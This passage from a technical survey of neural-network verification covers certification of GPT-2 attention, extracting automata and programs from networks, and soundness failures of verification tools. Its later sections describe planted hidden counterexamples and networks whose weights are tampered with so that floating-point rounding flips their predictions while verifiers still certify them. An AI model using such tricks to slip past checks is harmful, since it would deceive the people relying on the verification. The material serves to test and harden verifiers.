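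An earlier version of the method used a safety factor of 1.5, and an adversarial search refuted two of its certificates about GPT-2's next-token predictions. Zhang and colleagues then raised the factor to 2 for GPT-2, and they report no refuted certificates among 450 output checks on 150 inputs to GPT-2 and BERT-tiny. Because they chose the new factor to remove the known failures, this result is only weak evidence about other inputs.

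Other figures in the paper conflict with the claim of soundness. In the last layer of a small test transformer, the tool certified 85 per cent of cases, but only 80 per cent survived an attack. If both figures refer to the same cases, a sound tool cannot certify more cases than survive.

The certificates and the attack results conflict more in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where the method does not use the sampled estimate. One check there concerns the share of attention that goes to a chosen token. With ε = 0.001, the tool certified 95.4 per cent of 480 cases, but only 89 per cent survived the attack. With ε = 0.005, the figures were 85.4 and 44.8 per cent. Either nearly 200 certificates at the larger setting are false, or the attack and the certificate tested different things. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attack disrupted attention in certified cases, but a sound certificate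 should rule that out.

The check for the most-attended token, which produced the results for head 0.10, has no such conflict in this layer. The tool certified 70.2 per cent of cases at ε = 0.001, and 72.7 per cent survived the attack. But both checks use the same attention scores, so the results for head 0.10 need independent confirmation.

The method also becomes slower in larger models. In the second layer of GPT-2 small, it took about 22 seconds per input and certified 47.9 per cent of cases, while 78.1 per cent survived the attack. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, almost three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. In its second layer, an input of eight tokens took about 45 minutes. Even with ε halved to 0.0005, the method certified only 41.1 per cent of cases, although 90.9 per cent survived the attack.

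### Automata and programs extracted from networks

Extraction replaces the whole network with another kind of model, such as a finite automaton, which reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a learning algorithm that tests which strings the network accepts and builds a candidate automaton from the results. They compared this automaton with a coarse division of the network's hidden states. A disagreement meant that either the automaton was wrong or the division needed to be finer. Finding no disagreement did not prove that the automaton matched the network, because the comparison did not cover every string.

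In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks and tried to extract a Python program from each. They converted the networks' hidden states into bits or whole numbers, then searched for short formulas that described how these values change. This produced working programs for 32 of the tasks. A person can read such a program and prove things about it, but its agreement with the network has been checked only by testing.

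*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for transformers, with theorems about the error. A weighted automaton assigns a number to each move between states. For a given string, it multiplies the numbers along each possible path and adds the products, so its output can be a probability or a score.

The method first rewrites an attention layer as a recurrent network that reads one token at a time. For a fixed query, this network keeps a running average of the values and a running total of the softmax denominator. The published output step wrongly divides by the denominator again, and removing that division corrects the error. For example, if two tokens have values of 10 and 11 and both scores are zero, attention gives 10.5 but the published formula gives 5.25. A second problem is that the query comes from the last token, which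 the recurrent network has not yet read when it starts. With a finite vocabulary and no positional information, the network could keep separate totals for every possible last token.

The next step is to build a table, called a Hankel matrix, with a row for every beginning of a string and a column for every ending. Each entry is the network's output on the combined string. By a classical theorem, a weighted automaton with r states can compute a function exactly if the full, infinite table has rank r, which means that all its rows are weighted sums of just r of them. Agarwal and colleagues limit the table to beginnings and endings of up to θ tokens and calculate an automaton from it.

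Under their theorem, the automaton agrees exactly with the network on all strings of up to θ tokens if the finite table has rank r. This is false without the further condition that longer strings do not increase the rank. Consider a vocabulary with one token and a network that outputs 1 for strings of length 0, 1 and 2, but 100 for length 3. With θ = 1, the table has four entries, all equal to 1, so its rank is 1. However, the method also uses the output for length 3 to calculate the automaton's weights. The resulting automaton gives 25.75 for the string of length 1, where the network gives 1. The example also contradicts the theorem's bound for approximate tables, which would be zero here.

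With the extra condition, the automaton is exact for strings of every length, but even very simple attention heads fail it. Suppose a head attends equally to all tokens and gives the token "a" a value of 1 and "b" a value of 0. For an "a" followed by n copies of "b", the output is 1/(n + 1). The table then contains arbitrarily large Hilbert matrices, which always have full rank. So no weighted automaton with finitely many states can match this head on all strings, although one might approximate it closely.

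Agarwal and colleagues describe the method's computational demands as a fundamental bottleneck and have not tried it on a real transformer. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and θ = 2, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. The construction also covers only a single attention layer, so a complete transformer would need further theorems for the feed-forward layers and for how errors accumulate with depth.

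## Tests of whether the analysis tools are correct

A verification method with a valid soundness proof can still give wrong answers when implemented. The program may contain a bug, or rely on a library or outside solver that contains one. Even a bug-free program can give wrong answers about the deployed network, because most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers. The deployed network rounds the results of its operations, so it computes a slightly different function.

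### Penalties in the 2026 competition

In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that cost them a penalty. Ladner and colleagues report these counts for the regular track:

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 penalties on sentence classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
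| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classification (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shifts (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The published penalty counts include both false proofs and cases where a tool says a property is false but supplies no valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool by David Shriver, had a last-minute bug that made it write out invalid counterexamples. Its results are consistent with the bug causing its penalties. It received 661 penalties on sentence classification, where 662 properties are false, and the organisers accepted none of its counterexamples on any benchmark.

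A low penalty count is weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox samples the network at many points, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still got credit for 204 of them and received only two penalties.

### How the organisers judge a counterexample

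A tool that reports a property as false must supply an input that violates it. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for this, and ignore any network output that the tool reported. If the input does violate the property, they penalise every tool that reported the property as proved.

In earlier years, a counterexample could miss the problem's limits by up to a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. But with a tolerance on the inputs, one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In the two-neuron example, y is at most 2 when x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (1.0001, 0) would also count, and the network outputs 2.0002 there.

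Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet its limits exactly. The organisers kept a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output because a tool and ONNX Runtime may round differently. A counterexample that needs this tolerance earns full points, but tools that proved the property receive no penalty for it.

Two tools can give opposite answers to the same problem and both earn points. One benchmark in the extended track has 50 problems about cruise control. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, and neither was penalised. That makes 51 credited answers, so the organisers must have credited both a proof and a counterexample for at least one problem.

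### Problems with known answers

If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark at the 2023 competition, but these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an outside solver. ACT's proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 warrant similar caution.

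Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark tests tools on questions with known answers. It contains 100 random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables each, and exactly 50 of them have a solution. Manino translates each formula into a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A valid counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and keep the second at or below 0, so it is also a solution to the formula.

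α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 questions correctly. PyRAT answered 89 and made no mistakes. CORA had 99 correct answers and one penalty, while SuperSimple had 65 correct answers and 14 penalties.

SoundnessBench tests tools on networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. To build each network, Zhou and colleagues pick a random input with 10 to 75 numbers and give it one of two labels. They pick a second point near the edge of the allowed region around that input and train the network to give it the other label. At the same time, they search the region for other misclassified points and train the network to classify those correctly.

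These two goals conflict, and two adjustments made the training work. The wrong label has to score highest by only a small margin at the planted point, because a large margin makes the point easier to find. The training also reuses the points found in the last 300 rounds, since training on new points alone tended to undo earlier corrections.

Zhou and colleagues then searched each region much harder, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second attack program, and discarded every planted counterexample they found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In one network, inputs could change by 0.5, but the planted points were on average only 0.00026 from a correctly classified input.

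Four verifiers had 100 seconds for each problem. Three of them claimed to have proved properties that were false:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs by α,β-CROWN | By NeuralSAT | By Marabou (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, changes up to 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, changes up to 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tanh activations | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Two small vision transformers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

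The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from runs that split on neuron states. When the tools split the input set instead, α,β-CROWN still made six false proofs on the second network and NeuralSAT made three. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made none, although neither could run the transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both tools used the library auto_LiRPA, which assumed that each window starts where the previous one ends and gave wrong bounds, without any warning, when this was not so. Comparing the two tools' answers could not have exposed the error, because they shared it. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it works with the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown.

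A tool can pass SoundnessBench without being sound, because running out of time does not count as an error. It also matters whether developers know the answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* states that every problem in that year's version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably meant a bug. In the 2026 version, which mixed true and false properties, five tools each received credit for 14 proofs. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck 39, but PyRAT found only seven.

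### When the order of additions changes the answer

Suppose a calculator keeps only three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 1 to 1,000, so 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 gives 0. If it subtracts first, 1,000 − 1,000 + 1 gives 1. Computers make the same rounding error with larger numbers. Working from left to right, a computer gets 0 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, and 1 in double precision, which keeps 53.

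This can make a proved property false in practice. Add the following term to the output of the two-neuron network:

1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴).

The term is zero in exact arithmetic, so y is still at most 2, but in single precision the term is 1 and the deployed network outputs 3 at (1, 1). A verifier using double precision, or even exact arithmetic, would prove a bound that the deployed network exceeds.

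Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The resulting interval always contains the exact answer, but it may not contain the answer that the deployed network computes. For example, computing 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision is exact at every step, so the interval is [2, 2]. A processor that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the 1s separately rounds each 1 away and gets 0.

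Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that such failures exist for every standard floating-point format and rounding rule if the additions can happen in any order. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. A verifier could cover every result if it knew which orders give the lowest and highest sums, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find them.

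They also built networks that exploit this gap. They took a digit classifier and added a few neurons that compute sums like those above and change the network's predictions when the result differs from the expected one. Accuracy is 98.11 per cent normally and 0.11 per cent when the change is active. On a graphics processor, one of these networks had 0.11 per cent accuracy with images processed one at a time and 98.11 per cent with batches of ten.

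Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the change that depended on numerical precision. Of the three networks whose behavior depended on the order of additions, the easiest fooled none of the configurations, the second six, and the hardest all ten.

The tools aim to bound the exact function, and Szász and colleagues accept that they do, so these failures are not programming errors. The hardest network behaved normally in all eight environments where they ran it. The attacks require someone to tamper with the weights. In an ordinary network, rounding is likely to matter only when a property barely holds.

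However, an attacker can look for such borderline cases. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard constructed images that exploit rounding errors. They also made CROWN give wrong results by changing a network's weights or architecture. They recommend that verifiers model the deployed network's rounding, or that developers use quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

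Interval propagation is sound for a deployed network that always adds in the same known order, as long as the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. PyRAT's developers say the tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. The theorem of Szász and colleagues implies that this guarantee could not cover every order of additions if PyRAT bounds only one of them.

### Proof certificates

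Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof certificate allows a similar check when the verifier reports that no counterexample exists. The verifier records the cases it considered and, for each one, a short calculation showing that no input in that case breaks the property. A separate, much simpler program then checks the certificate.

For linear inequalities, the calculation consists of multiplying some of them by non-negative numbers and adding them up. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there is always a combination of this kind that gives a contradiction, a result known as Farkas' lemma. The following table is a complete certificate that y is at most 2 in the two-neuron network:

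| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2·x1 | 2 times x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x1 − x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | None | y = 0 |

The checker confirms that the four cases cover every input, that each formula follows from the network's weights, and that the sums are correct. The verifier has already done the difficult part of the search, which is choosing the splits and finding the multipliers. If a bug in the verifier leads to a false proof, the certificate will fail the check.

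The checker can also have bugs, but it is small enough to prove correct. It can also use exact fractions, since it does not need to be as fast as the verifier. But even a perfect checker confirms only a statement about exact arithmetic, so a certificate does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

Certificates also make verification slower. Elboher and colleagues write in their 2025 paper on proofs for abstract networks that certificates tend to take up a lot of memory. The verifier may also have to switch off optimisations that its proof format cannot express. The version of Marabou that produces certificates records every case it considered, so a certificate can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

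Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require a certificate for every claimed proof. Another approach is to prove that the verification method itself is sound. Elboher and colleagues mention a programming language for defining verifiers and certifying their soundness, which covers methods based on linear bounds.

### Certificates for a smaller network

Elboher and colleagues try to shorten certificates with the two-part proof described earlier. The proof first shows that a smaller network includes every behaviour of the original, then proves the property for the smaller network.

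In the two-neuron example, suppose the property is that y is at most 4. The tool replaces h2 with a number p between 0 and 2, so that y = h1 + p. To check the first part, the checker calculates that x1 − x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h2 lies between 0 and 2. It also confirms that the rest of the network is unchanged. Every output of the original network is therefore also a possible output of the smaller one.

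For the second part, Marabou can treat p as an extra input that feeds directly into y. If h1 is active, y equals x1 + x2 + p, which is at most 4. If h1 is inactive, y equals p, which is at most 2. This certificate has two cases, compared with four for the full network.

Producing a certificate takes extra work, so the proposed procedure first checks the smaller network with any fast verifier, without recording a proof. It generates the certificate's two parts only after the verifier reports that the property holds. If the verifier finds a spurious counterexample, or the tool cannot produce one of the parts, the procedure adds detail to the smaller network and tries again. The checker receives both networks and the property, so it does not need to decide which neurons to remove.

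Elboher and colleagues have only a design so far, but they expect the certificates to be much smaller. A mistake in their worked example shows why the first part needs checking. They calculate that the deleted neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, but their Marabou query allows only −0.05 to 0.45. The smaller network in that query does not include the original's behaviour, so a proof about it would not apply to the original. A checker that recalculated the interval would reject the query.
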